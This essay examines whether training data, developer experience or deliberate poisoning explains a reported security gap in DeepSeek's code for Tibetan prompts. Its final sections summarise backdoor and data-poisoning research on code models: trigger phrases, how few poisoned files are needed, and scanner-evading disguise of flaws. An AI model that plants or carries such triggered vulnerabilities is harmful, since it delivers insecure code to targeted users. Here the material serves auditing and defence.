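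Asare and colleagues later gave Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Copilot repeated the flaw in 33.3 percent of these cases and avoided it in 25.5 percent. Copilot may have seen some of the original files in training, so part of the repetition could be memorisation. But a model that had learned only the flawed versions would not have avoided the flaw in a quarter of the cases.

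Models reproduce some flaws at different rates from human programmers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used Semgrep to compare human-written Java with code from several models. Semgrep flagged DeepSeek-Coder's code for writing sensitive information to log files 30,031 times, about eight times as often as the human code (3,736). Code from Alibaba's Qwen model also had more of these warnings than the human code, but did at least as well on SQL injection.

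One possible reason for such differences is the way a model chooses its next token. Developers can set a temperature, T, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. Suppose that the model has to choose between an insecure and a secure way to write a line, and that it assigns the insecure one a probability p at the standard temperature of 1. At temperature T, it chooses the insecure one with probability

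q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model at a temperature of 1 writes the insecure version 40 percent of the time for one region and 20 percent of the time for everyone else, the gap is 20 points. At 0.5, the rates fall to about 31 and 6 percent, so the gap widens to 25 points. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always picks the more likely version, which is the secure one for both groups, and the gap disappears. But if the original rates had been 60 and 40 percent, a temperature close to zero would produce insecure code almost every time for the region and almost never for everyone else. An auditor therefore needs to test several temperatures, because the same training data can produce no gap or a very large one.

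### Differences between weaknesses and programming languages

The results for particular weaknesses fit the idea that models copy common coding habits. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 tasks with the temperature set to zero. The models wrote vulnerable code in 87 percent of the tasks involving integer arithmetic, 67 percent of those involving memory allocation and 25 percent of those involving cryptography. A typical mistake was to reserve memory for n numbers without checking whether n was large enough to overflow the size calculation. Blain and Noiseux attribute this to public C code, which they say overwhelmingly lacks that check. The explanation is plausible, but they did not count how often the check appears in a corpus.

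Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write a total of 380,800 programs in five programming languages, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. For most models, C programs had the highest vulnerability rate. In every model family, including DeepSeek and Qwen, the newest version produced more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest. Log injection, in which an attacker slips false entries into a program's records, remained common in most models' code.

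A programming language's rules can also prevent or permit a mistake. *SoK* (2025) tested models that translated programs between languages. Translating into C tended to add vulnerabilities, while translating into Python removed integer overflows because Python's integers have no fixed size. Part of this difference came from the languages' rules rather than the quality of the training examples.

A regional gap could also come from the model's choice of tools. If a place name makes a model more likely to choose C or an old version of PHP, the model's code could become less secure even though the region's programmers are as careful as anyone else. The auditor can test this by specifying the programming language and main software libraries in every prompt. If the gap disappears, the name was affecting the choice of tools.

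### Training on cleaned code

Improta and colleagues ran the most informative causal test. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion weights, training them further to write a Python function from a description. One copy learned from all 4.4 million functions, and the other from the 4.2 million that remained after the researchers removed those that Semgrep flagged or could not parse. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

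| Model | Functions with any quality issue | Security issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.09% | about 5,150 |
| Fine-tuned on all the functions | 5.85% | about 5,030 |
| Fine-tuned on the cleaned functions | 2.16% | about 2,760 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published totals and the share of issues that concerned security. Cleaning the data cut quality issues of all kinds by 69 percent but security issues by only 45 percent. It barely reduced correctness, since the two fine-tuned models solved 51 and 50 percent of the problems in a standard programming test.

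This is good evidence that flawed training code causes flawed output, because the two models differed only in their fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence about security. The study used Semgrep both to clean the data and to evaluate the results, so the second model may have learned to avoid patterns that Semgrep recognises while still making mistakes that it misses. Some of the improvements also had little to do with real attacks. In the example Improta and colleagues print, the first model hashed a vehicle's listing number with MD5, and the second used a newer method. MD5 is outdated and dangerous for passwords, but using it on a listing number is probably harmless.

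Xia and Alalfi ran a similar but much smaller experiment with CodeT5, an older model. They tested the two versions on five prompts, and most of the answers were unusable. On the one prompt where they could compare security, the version trained on everything produced a database query vulnerable to SQL injection, while the other produced an attempt at a safe one. Xia and Alalfi describe this as weak support.

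In the opposite kind of experiment, researchers deliberately add insecure code. Improta and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions and varied the share that was vulnerable. As that share rose, the models wrote vulnerable code more often.

These experiments show that the data explanation could account for an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. Only about 1 percent of the functions in the full dataset had a security problem, yet the model trained on that dataset produced 82 percent more security issues than the one trained on the cleaned version. CrowdStrike reported a 43 percent rise for Tibet. But the experiments differ from the explanation in two large ways.

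All three experiments changed the fine-tuning data, whereas public regional code would mostly enter a model during pretraining. Fine-tuning comes later and concentrates on one task, so each example probably has more influence. The 4.4 million functions contained at most 4.5 billion tokens, less than 0.25% of the 2 trillion DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on. A few thousand bad files among hundreds of billions of other tokens could have a much smaller effect. But more than half of the security issues remained after fine-tuning on the cleaned functions, and some of those probably came from patterns the model had learned in pretraining.

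The experiments also measured whether insecure training code makes a model write less secure code for everyone. The regional explanation requires this to happen only when a prompt names the region, and none of these experiments attached a name to the flawed functions. A direct test could again use the invented Verani people. The investigator would take a collection of login scripts, add "for a Verani community group" to some of the insecure ones, and give an equal number of secure ones the name of another invented people. If the regional explanation works, a small model trained from scratch on these scripts should write less secure logins for the Verani. The investigator could vary the number of labelled scripts from a few hundred to tens of thousands to learn whether the amount of Tibetan code likely to be in a real corpus would be enough to cause this effect.

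### Training models to write secure code

Developers can also try to counteract insecure code in the training data with security tuning, which is extra training aimed at safer code. Blain and Noiseux describe an early method, SVEN (2023), as training a vector that steers the model towards secure output. SVEN doesn't change the model's own weights, so it relies mainly on secure patterns the model has already learned. Two later methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, do change the weights. SafeCoder mixes examples of secure and insecure code into ordinary post-training, while ProSec trains the model to prefer secure answers to insecure ones. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) returns to steering by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

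The cleaned-data experiment works as a simple form of security tuning. It kept DeepSeek-Coder's earlier training and added a relatively small amount of clean code, which nearly halved the security issues that Semgrep found. Such tuning makes it harder for a regional flaw to survive from pretraining to the finished model. However, general security tuning might reduce every group's vulnerability rate without making the rates equal. If it halved them all, rates of 40 percent for a region and 20 percent for everyone else would become 20 and 10 percent, leaving a 10-point gap. To close the gap, the developer might have to include secure examples that mention the region.

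Santos de Moura and colleagues measured an improvement across successive models, which shows that insecure public code doesn't permanently determine a model's vulnerability rate. Their results can't show how much of the improvement came from security tuning, because the developers may also have filtered their training data or built more capable models.

### Prompts in different human languages

A prompt in Japanese should make a model draw on text by Japanese programmers at least as strongly as an English prompt that mentions Japan. If regional differences in the training data had a large effect on security, changing the prompt's language might therefore change the vulnerability rate.

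Yamagishi, Sasa and Fujii (2024), in *Analysis of the Effect of the Difference between Japanese and English Input*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4. They prompted it in English, plain Japanese and polite Japanese for two kinds of program in Python, C and JavaScript, and collected 25 answers for each combination. Comparing the plain and polite Japanese prompts showed how much the answers varied when only the phrasing changed. The researchers judged the 450 programs by hand.

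In five of the six combinations of task and programming language, the language of the prompt made no significant difference. The exception was encryption in Python, where Japanese prompts produced safer code. Of the usable programs, 11 of 24 were secure with the English prompt, compared with 21 of 25 with plain Japanese and 23 of 25 with polite Japanese. The difference between English and plain Japanese (p = 0.002) remained significant after correcting for six comparisons. Most of the insecure programs from the English prompt were insecure because they saved the secret key in an ordinary text file. The programming language mattered more than the prompt language, since almost every encryption program in C was insecure with both English and Japanese prompts.

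Afrin and colleagues covered more languages but did not measure vulnerabilities directly. They had native speakers correct translations of 460 tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, then gave the translated tasks to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5. Non-English prompts did not consistently produce worse code. In one set of Python tasks, all three models passed more tests with Chinese prompts than with English ones, but this did not hold in a second set.

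Code written from Hindi prompts was somewhat worse than code from prompts in the other languages, with more of the bugs and awkward constructions that static analysers flag. Claude passed 18 percent of the Java tests with Hindi prompts and 37 percent with English ones. India has many programmers, so a shortage of Indian code probably isn't the reason. A shortage of technical writing in Hindi is more plausible, because it could leave the model less able to interpret the prompt. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when prompts are less clear, so a gap between languages could arise even if the model had learned nothing bad about the region's programmers.

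Together, these results are mild evidence against a strong regional effect. The programs in Afrin and colleagues' study almost always used English names for variables and functions, whatever the language of the prompt, which suggests that the models draw on a shared body of code. The studies did not include Tibetan or Uyghur, where any effect might be larger. Differences between languages also cannot directly explain CrowdStrike's results, since all of its prompts were in English.

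### Models that recognise their own mistakes

A model may write insecure code even though it has learned a secure alternative. Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review the security of 89 programs that the models had written, each with a proven flaw. The models identified 70 of them, or 79 percent, as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have learned about these flaws but don't apply what they learned when they write code.

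The result is less impressive than it looks because all 89 programs were flawed, so a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. Llama 4 came close to doing this in the *Words Speak Louder Than Code* tests. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, a small Qwen coding model did about as well as chance when asked directly whether code was vulnerable, and several larger models tended to call code secure instead.

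Repairing code is a better test of whether a model knows the secure pattern. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) gave models programs with known flaws and counted a repair as successful only if the expected secure pattern had replaced the insecure one. The models succeeded 77 percent of the time. The test recognised repairs by matching fixed text patterns, so it can't guarantee that every repaired program was safe, but the models must have learned many of the secure patterns.

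The effect of security instructions supports the same conclusion, though its size varies greatly. In a test with 50 prompts, Blain and Noiseux found that a general instruction to write secure code lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent and hardly affected memory allocation. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites studies in which advice about specific weaknesses reduced vulnerabilities by 77 and 94.5 percent. The instructions, tasks and judges all differed, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Specific advice may work better because it tells the model which precaution to take, but that also makes it weaker evidence that the model knew what to do without help.

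These findings count against the simplest data explanation, that a model writes insecure code for Tibet because it never learned to write secure code. CrowdStrike's judge considered most of DeepSeek-R1's code secure when the prompt named no customer, so the model had evidently learned how. But bad regional data could still cause a gap. If insecure logins often appeared near the word "Tibet" in the training data, a model trained to predict likely code might write one for a Tibetan customer, even though it could write a secure login or repair the insecure one if asked.

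## Checking whether developer experience explains the gap

TechSpot relayed a version of the data explanation in which programmers in Tibet might have less experience and DeepSeek might have learned from their mistakes. This explanation holds only if inexperienced programmers write less secure code and the model writes as they do when a prompt names their region. Researchers have tested the claim about programmers many times, with mixed results, but have tested the claim about models much less.

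### Experience and vulnerabilities in public projects

Open-source projects record who proposed each change, so researchers can trace a vulnerability to its author. In *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), Bosu, Carver and colleagues examined 267,046 changes submitted for review in ten projects and found vulnerabilities in 413. Experienced contributors wrote most of the 413, presumably because they wrote most of the code. But a change by a less experienced contributor was between 1.8 and 24 times as likely to be vulnerable.

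The rate of flaws matters more than the total here, because a model learns how common a flaw is in a given kind of code. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects and attributed 43 percent of the contributing changes to newcomers and 40 percent to experts. Without a count of the harmless changes each group made, these shares can't show which group introduced flaws at a higher rate. The tracing was also rough, since only 68 percent of the links the researchers checked by hand were correct.

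*VCCFinder* (Perl, Dechand and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 66 C and C++ projects, 0.49 percent of commits (recorded changes) by new contributors introduced a known vulnerability, compared with 0.10 percent of those by frequent contributors. The counts behind these rates add up to about 351,000 commits, but the paper describes a dataset of 170,860, so the five-to-one ratio may not be exact. Commit size may also explain some of the difference between the two groups. Vulnerable commits added 306 lines on average, compared with 72 for other commits, so a group that submits its work in large commits will look careless when vulnerabilities are counted per commit.

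A newcomer to a project may also be an excellent programmer. Perl and colleagues counted anyone with less than 1 percent of a project's commits as new, and in a project as large as the Linux kernel that could include people who have worked on it for years. Tracey and Goldberg (2023), in *Grading on a Curve*, used a better measure, the number of commits an author had already made when the vulnerability went in. They compared parts of the Firefox browser written in C++ or C with replacements written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. If j is the author's running count of commits, the estimated chance that a commit introduces a vulnerability is

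C++: P(j) = 0.04 × j^(−0.347)

Rust: P(j) = 0.0006 × j^(0.1)

For C++, the chance that a commit is vulnerable falls from 4 percent on a developer's first commit to about 0.8 percent on the hundredth. For Rust, it starts at 0.06 percent and rises slightly, to about 0.1 percent. The Rust estimate is based on only 14 vulnerable commits, and its exponent is uncertain enough that the true curve could be flat. Tracey and Goldberg suggest that memory errors, which made up at least 87 percent of the C++ vulnerabilities, are easy to make even in simple code, so beginners make many of them. Once the language prevents those errors, most of the remaining flaws are in difficult parts of the program, which experienced people tend to write.

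By these estimates, a first-time contributor using Rust was more than ten times safer than someone making their hundredth commit in C++. The choice of language could therefore matter more than a large regional difference in experience.

Experience also seems to matter less in Java, another language that prevents most memory errors. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, ran a static analyser on 2,324 projects that used Java's standard encryption tools. It flagged 64 percent of the uses as insecure. A developer's share of secure uses did not clearly depend on how many uses they had written or how many different tools they had tried.

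The least active developers, however, differed significantly from the others. At least half of those with two to four uses had no secure uses. Hazhirpasand and colleagues set this result aside because a share calculated from two or three cases can easily be zero. Their concern is reasonable, but dismissing the result could also hide a real weakness among beginners.

Studies of ordinary bugs also disagree. In 14 Java projects, *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) found that developers became less likely to introduce bugs as they gained experience. *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* found that the more experienced developers introduced the bugs in five Java systems, though they also made the more complex changes.

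### Giving programmers the same task

An experiment can remove differences in task difficulty by giving everyone the same task. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) paid 159 developers from 42 countries to write part of a Python website with registration, login and a personal list of links. Participants used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Two researchers scored each program from 0 to 5, with one point for safe password storage and one for avoiding each of four common flaws, including SQL injection.

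More experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, while neither version of Gemini made a significant difference. Gemini didn't make up for a lack of experience, which weakens the idea that shared AI assistants will soon make code from every region equally secure. However, the researchers could assign people to use Gemini but couldn't assign them experience, so other advantages that go with experience, such as better training, may explain part of the effect. They also told everybody to pay attention to security, so the study measured what people can do when reminded, whereas much public code is written without a reminder.

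Earlier experiments had less consistent results. In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 307 GitHub users and found differences by years of experience, but none between students and professionals. By contrast, Jost and colleagues cite a study of password storage by Naiakshina and colleagues in which years of Java experience had no significant effect. Jost and colleagues also describe an experiment with 54 Android developers, in which those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. Programmers worldwide copy from Stack Overflow, so some insecure habits probably have little to do with region.

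Developer experience probably improves security, most clearly in C and C++. But the effect varies too much with the programming language, the task and the definition of experience for a single ratio to apply to Tibetan login pages.

### Experience by region

These studies don't establish that programmers in one region are less experienced than those in another, and I know of no such comparison for Tibet or Xinjiang.

 

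Jost and colleagues' sample is unsuitable for ranking countries. It includes 33 people from Pakistan, 27 from India, 13 from the United States and 11 from Nigeria, all recruited through one freelancing website.

A country where the number of programmers is growing quickly, such as India, must have many newcomers, but they don't necessarily write much of its public code. If 80 percent of a country's programmers are beginners who publish one file each, and the other 20 percent publish 20 files each, beginners write only 17 percent of the files.

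New contributors made about 27 percent of the commits that Perl and colleagues counted. Their figures roughly imply that new contributors would have to make about 49 percent of a region's commits for its vulnerability rate to be 43 percent above average, the increase CrowdStrike reported for the Tibetan industrial control system. Such a region could exist, but for developer experience to explain the increase, the model would also have to reproduce the region's rate in full, and the five-to-one ratio would have to hold for beginners in general, not only for people new to a project.

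Nationality is a poor measure of skill because programmers within any country vary widely, and those who publish code are not a random sample of them. An investigator should measure experience directly, for example by counting each author's earlier commits, and then compare code by equally experienced authors from different regions. Experience may explain the regional difference if it disappears in this comparison. Otherwise, the cause is something else, such as older software or less code review.

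### Whether models imitate the author they infer

A model trained to predict text should match the quality of the text that comes before, since a file that begins badly usually continues badly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, by placing sample solutions before a new task. Codex wrote worse code when the samples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The difference was greater in larger models.

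Pearce and colleagues tried something similar for security in their study of Copilot, which ran on Codex. They made many small changes to one scenario, a Python program that needed a database query. Changing the author's name in a comment had little effect. Adding another database function to the file had a large effect. Copilot tended to write a secure query if that function was secure and an insecure one if it wasn't.

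Both results are old and concern models that mainly completed files, but they suggest that code influences a model much more than a statement about who wrote it. CrowdStrike's prompts contained no code to imitate, and they described the customer, not the programmer. For inexperience to explain the gap, DeepSeek would have had to infer from "based in Tibet" that the programmer was also Tibetan and therefore inexperienced.

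Gupta and colleagues removed most of that guesswork by stating how much experience the developer the model was helping had, one year for a junior and seven for a senior. The averages below are calculated from their published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and combine the three nationalities and three genders.

| Developer described in the prompt | Puzzles solved | Maintainability index (higher is better) |
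|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 75.6 |
| Senior | 66.5% | 72.5 |
| Junior | 65.4% | 68.2 |

The maintainability index uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easy it will be to change. Gemini gave junior developers less maintainable code than seniors in all nine combinations of nationality and gender, and less correct code in eight of them. Stated experience therefore seems to affect the code Gemini writes.

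It is less clear that Gemini was imitating a junior developer. If it had matched its code to the developer's skill, mentioning a senior developer should have made the code more maintainable, or at least no less so. But those programs were also less maintainable than the ones written with no description of the developer. Gemini may instead have adapted its code to the reader, perhaps by spelling out more steps for a beginner. Gupta and colleagues also warn that comments in the developer's native language could lengthen a program and so affect the maintainability index. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference in maintainability.

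Neither model showed a pattern in security, but contest puzzles offer few chances for a security mistake. Repeating the comparison with login pages and database searches would test the experience explanation much better. If mentioning "a junior developer" doesn't make the code less secure on those tasks, an unstated guess that Tibetan programmers are junior probably doesn't either.

### Training with labels for source and quality

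Models can learn to connect a label with a quality of text if developers add the label during training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored pieces of training text and marked each as good or bad. One of their tests used Python code, scored by how well it followed a standard style guide. Asking the trained model for text marked "good" greatly reduced the content they wanted to avoid.

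Li, Allal and colleagues (2023) also used labels to train *StarCoder*, a code model that preceded StarCoder2. Some training files began with the file's name, the repository's name and the repository's approximate number of GitHub stars. The model solved 33.6 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, and 40.8 percent when the prompt began with a suitable file name and a comment introducing a correct solution.

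That increase of 7.2 percentage points is nearly as large as CrowdStrike's Tibet gap, so a short phrase can have an effect of about that size. The score rose partly because StarCoder had sometimes left its answer blank, as the author of an exercise sheet would, and the new opening made a finished solution more likely. However, the phrase described the code itself, while "based in Tibet" has no direct bearing on the code's quality.

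In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents. After training, adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made the model's output less harmful, and adding an invented quiz-site address improved its answers to general-knowledge questions.

The invented address shows that a model can predict the quality of a source from the meaning of its name. A model might similarly predict poor code from a region that news articles describe as remote or short of engineers, even if its training data included no code from there. The training data would then cause the gap, but cleaning up the regional code would not close it.

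These labels had advantages over a place name. Developers put them in a fixed position beside many documents, and Korbak and colleagues designed their experiment so that the labels tracked quality. A mention of Tibet appears in few files, in no fixed position, and may not be consistently related to security.

### How much weight a bad source would need

A simple formula shows how strongly a cue would have to steer a model towards bad code. Suppose the model's answers are a blend of what it learned from several sources, such as professional projects and student exercises. Then

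P(insecure | cue) = Σ P(source | cue) × P(insecure | source)

where the sum runs over the sources. P(source | cue) is the weight that the model gives a source after reading the cue, and the weights add up to 1.

CrowdStrike reported 19 percent vulnerable code without a cue and 27.2 percent for the industrial control system in Tibet. If the cue adds one bad source with weight w and vulnerability rate r, and everything else stays at 19 percent, then

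0.19 × (1 − w) + r × w = 0.272

w = 0.082 / (r − 0.19)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a rise from 22.8 to 27.2 percent, in case 22.8 percent is the correct rate for an industrial control system with no place named.

| Vulnerability rate of the bad source | Weight needed, from 19% | Weight needed, from 22.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 61% |
| 40% | 39% | 26% |
| 50% | 26% | 16% |
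| 75% | 15% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 6% |

The studies of programmers suggest where beginners' code might fall in this table. Using the lower ratio from Bosu and colleagues, beginners' code would be 1.8 times as likely to be vulnerable as ordinary code, whose rate is 19 percent, and would need a weight of 54 percent. Using the ratio from Perl and colleagues, it would be five times as likely to be vulnerable and would need a weight of only 11 percent. Applying either ratio to a 19 percent baseline is questionable, because both come from projects in which well under 1 percent of changes contained a known vulnerability.

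Although Tibetan code is rare, one place name could still give a bad source a weight of 26 percent. Suppose that 7,100 of the 312 million files that handle logins, passwords or database searches belong to projects that mention Tibet, in line with rough estimates for The Stack v3. To give those files a weight of 26 percent, the model would have to treat the prompt as about 16,000 times more likely to accompany one of them than any other file, and a place name alone could be that distinctive.

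But the prompt contains more than the name. CrowdStrike's system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant", which is much more like the examples used in post-training than like a volunteer's website. The rest of the prompt described a programming task that could have come from anywhere. All of this should make the model more likely to answer as an assistant normally does, so a weight of 26 percent seems too high for a passing mention of Tibet, and even 10 percent seems a lot.

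A weight this large should also make the model's code worse in ways other than security. If beginners' programs worked 50 percent of the time and the model's usual programs 90 percent, a 26 percent weight on beginners' code would lower the success rate to about 80 percent. An auditor could look for this drop, along with outdated libraries and clumsy structure. CrowdStrike's example of an invalid PHP program for a Tibetan bank fits this prediction, but it is only one response. If only security got worse, imitation of beginners would be an unlikely cause.

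The formula simplifies in several ways. The 19 percent baseline presumably includes some bad code, so the cue might only increase the weight of a source that was always there. In the most favourable case, where one source is always secure and the other never is, the cue has to move only 8.2 percent of the weight. A model can also shift between sources as it writes. Each line becomes part of the text it continues, so one careless line can make another more likely, as the Codex experiment would suggest. Post-training can also change how a model answers without making it resemble any group of human authors.

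The formula applies to any source of flawed code, so different sources can produce the same rate. A learned habit of giving disfavoured groups bad code, with a 10 percent weight and a flaw every time, would produce the same 27.2 percent as a larger share of beginners' code. An auditor could distinguish the two by stating the programmer's experience as well as the place. The test would compare "written by a senior engineer in Lhasa" with "written by a senior engineer in Thimphu", the capital of Bhutan, then repeat both with "junior". If the model had been guessing that Tibetan programmers lack experience, stating their experience should remove most of the gap. If the gap came from a political association with Tibet, it should remain.

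## Checking for deliberate tampering

Even if a region's own programmers did not cause a security gap, someone may have planted insecure code that mentions the region. Researchers have made such attacks work on code models, and two teams aimed them at a single programmer or project. None of their experiments targeted a region or an ethnic group.

### How poisoned code reaches a corpus

Anyone can publish a repository on GitHub, and software usually decides which repositories go into a corpus. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) noted that developers of code models often chose repositories by their stars. About 600 stars were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular Python projects, and online services sold stars. The Stack v3 would include an original repository even if it had no stars, so an attacker would only have to keep the code online until the crawl.

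Attackers can also poison a model during post-training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. However, developers often write or commission their own post-training datasets, which makes the data harder for outsiders to tamper with.

### How training links a trigger to a flaw

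Most of these attacks aim to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The attacker publishes files in which the trigger comes shortly before insecure code. Secure code appears without the trigger in ordinary files elsewhere in the corpus, or in extra files from the attacker. Training then leads the model to associate the trigger with insecure code, because doing so improves its predictions on both kinds of file.

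A model learns to link a region's name with insecure code much faster from poisoned data than from ordinary bad code. Suppose 20 percent of all login pages are insecure, but the rate is 40 percent among login pages that mention a certain region. A model that ignores the region's name assigns insecure code a probability of 20 percent. Its average training loss on the regional pages is 0.78, counting only the choice between secure and insecure code and using natural logarithms. Learning the true regional rate would lower the loss by about 0.1 per page, to 0.67.

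If an attacker wrote all the pages that mention the region and made every one insecure, a model that ignores the region's name would have a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61, on each page. A model that has learned the link would have almost no loss. Learning the link would therefore reduce the loss about 15 times as much on each poisoned page as on an ordinary regional page.

### Attacks aimed at one project or programmer

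Schuster and colleagues tested poisoning on two systems that suggest code as a programmer types. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was a copy of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its programming tools. The training code came from 2,800 popular repositories. The researchers tried to make the systems suggest an insecure encryption mode, an obsolete version of SSL (a protocol for protecting internet connections) or too few rounds of scrambling when turning a password into a key.

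In the targeted version, the systems were meant to make the bad suggestion only in one project's files. The trigger was text found near the top of those files and rarely elsewhere, such as a comment with the programmer's name or the name of one of the project's modules. A company's copyright notice would also work. This targeted attack is the closest precedent for an attack on a region, since a notice naming a Tibetan organisation could also act as a trigger. Using a notice this way also fits Heim's point that coding agents read licence notices without anyone typing them into a prompt.

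The table gives the share of files in which the insecure option was the system's first suggestion, before and after poisoning.

| System and flaw | Files of the targeted project | Other files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSL version | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2, password scrambling | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Pythia, SSL version | 0% → 96.7% | 0% → 11.7% |
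| Pythia, encryption mode | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

In four of the five cases, the attack produced a gap of 12 to 85 percentage points, larger than the 8.2 points that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. It also made the suggestions worse for everybody else, so an auditor who measured only the gap would miss much of the harm. The poisoned systems were as accurate as before on ordinary code, so a general ability test would not have revealed the attack.

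The attack's effect on other projects nearly disappeared when the attacker could train the model directly instead of adding files to its training corpus. GPT-2 then suggested the insecure encryption mode first in 73.6 percent of the targeted files and 0.3 percent of the others. A model developer who wanted to sabotage one group's code could therefore target that code more precisely than an outsider who publishes bad repositories.

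These were small models by today's standards, and attacking GPT-2 took 3,000 flawed files and 3,000 safe ones for each target. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used far fewer in *TrojanPuzzle*. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a 350-million-weight code model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 percent) were poisoned. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of flaw, including SQL injection.

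When the flawed code was visible in the poisoned files, the model produced the intended flaw at least once in ten attempts for 42 percent of the test prompts. When the flawed code was hidden in comments, the figure was 41 percent. In the TrojanPuzzle version, the poisoned files never contained the complete flaw, and the model had to fill in a missing word from the surrounding code. This version succeeded for 20 percent of the prompts.

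Those figures look more alarming than CrowdStrike's partly because a prompt counts as a success if any of its ten answers contains the flaw. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a 42 percent success rate would require only about 5 percent of individual answers to contain the flaw. The share is higher if some prompts are more susceptible than others. An attack of this strength could produce a gap about as large as the one for Tibet.

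Poisoning had slight side effects. It did not change how well the model predicted ordinary code, but after three passes through the data, the poisoned models solved 14.6 percent of a standard set of programming problems within 50 attempts, compared with 17.7 percent for a model trained on clean files. A version of CodeGen with 2.7 billion weights was slightly less susceptible to poisoning than the small one.

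Aghakhani and colleagues also aimed the attack at one developer. The trigger was a line naming that developer as the code's author, and the flaw let a visitor request files from outside the intended folder. After three training passes, the model produced the flaw at least once in 50 attempts for 45 to 75 percent of the prompts, depending on the version of the attack. Before poisoning, the figure was 12.5 percent. But they tested this attack only on prompts that contained the developer's name, so the result doesn't show how much worse the named developer's code was than anyone else's.

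### Disguising the flaw

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that makes poisoned training data harder to detect. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite flawed code until scanners no longer recognise the flaw, while keeping the flaw itself. The poisoned model then writes the disguised version too, so scanning its output doesn't help much either.

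The researchers again used the small CodeGen model and 160 poisoned files out of 80,000. In one version, the trigger was an English sentence in a comment. After one pass through the data, the flaw appeared in 178 of 400 answers when the prompt included the sentence and in 2 of 400 when it did not. The poisoned model's general performance did not fall.

The attack was less precise when the trigger was a line of code. When the trigger was a common line that loads part of a web framework, the model produced the flaw in 157 of 400 answers to prompts with that line and 32 of 400 answers to prompts without it. Yan and colleagues suggest that such triggers are harder for the model to distinguish from normal code. A phrase like "for a Tibetan community centre" is closer to the English sentence, so it might make a fairly precise trigger.

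Ten people with programming experience then used a poisoned model for a small task. All of them, including the six with a background in security, kept at least one of the two planted flaws in their programs.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Studies of poisoning often report the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. In the study by Aghakhani and colleagues, a share of 0.2 percent was only 160 files, but the same share of the 15.6 billion files with contents in The Stack v3 would be 31 million. The large size of modern corpora protects them if an attack's success depends on the share of files poisoned, but not if it depends on the number.

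Aghakhani and colleagues found early evidence that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share of the training data. When they doubled the clean data but kept the same 160 poisoned files, halving the poisoned share to 0.1 percent, the attack's success rates hardly changed. For one flaw, they lowered the share to 0.067 percent and saw no significant difference.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

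The planted behaviour was gibberish, not a vulnerability. Producing random tokens after a phrase may be much easier to learn than writing a working login page with a subtle flaw. Souly and colleagues say that future work should test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They found the same pattern for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and for fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present.

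The difference between a number and a share grows quickly with the corpus. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. If s is the share an attack needs, D the number of tokens in the corpus and ℓ the length of a document, the attacker needs

n = s × D / ℓ

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. The table shows how many documents would be needed to keep that share. Its last row uses the size of the Mellum2 corpus, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

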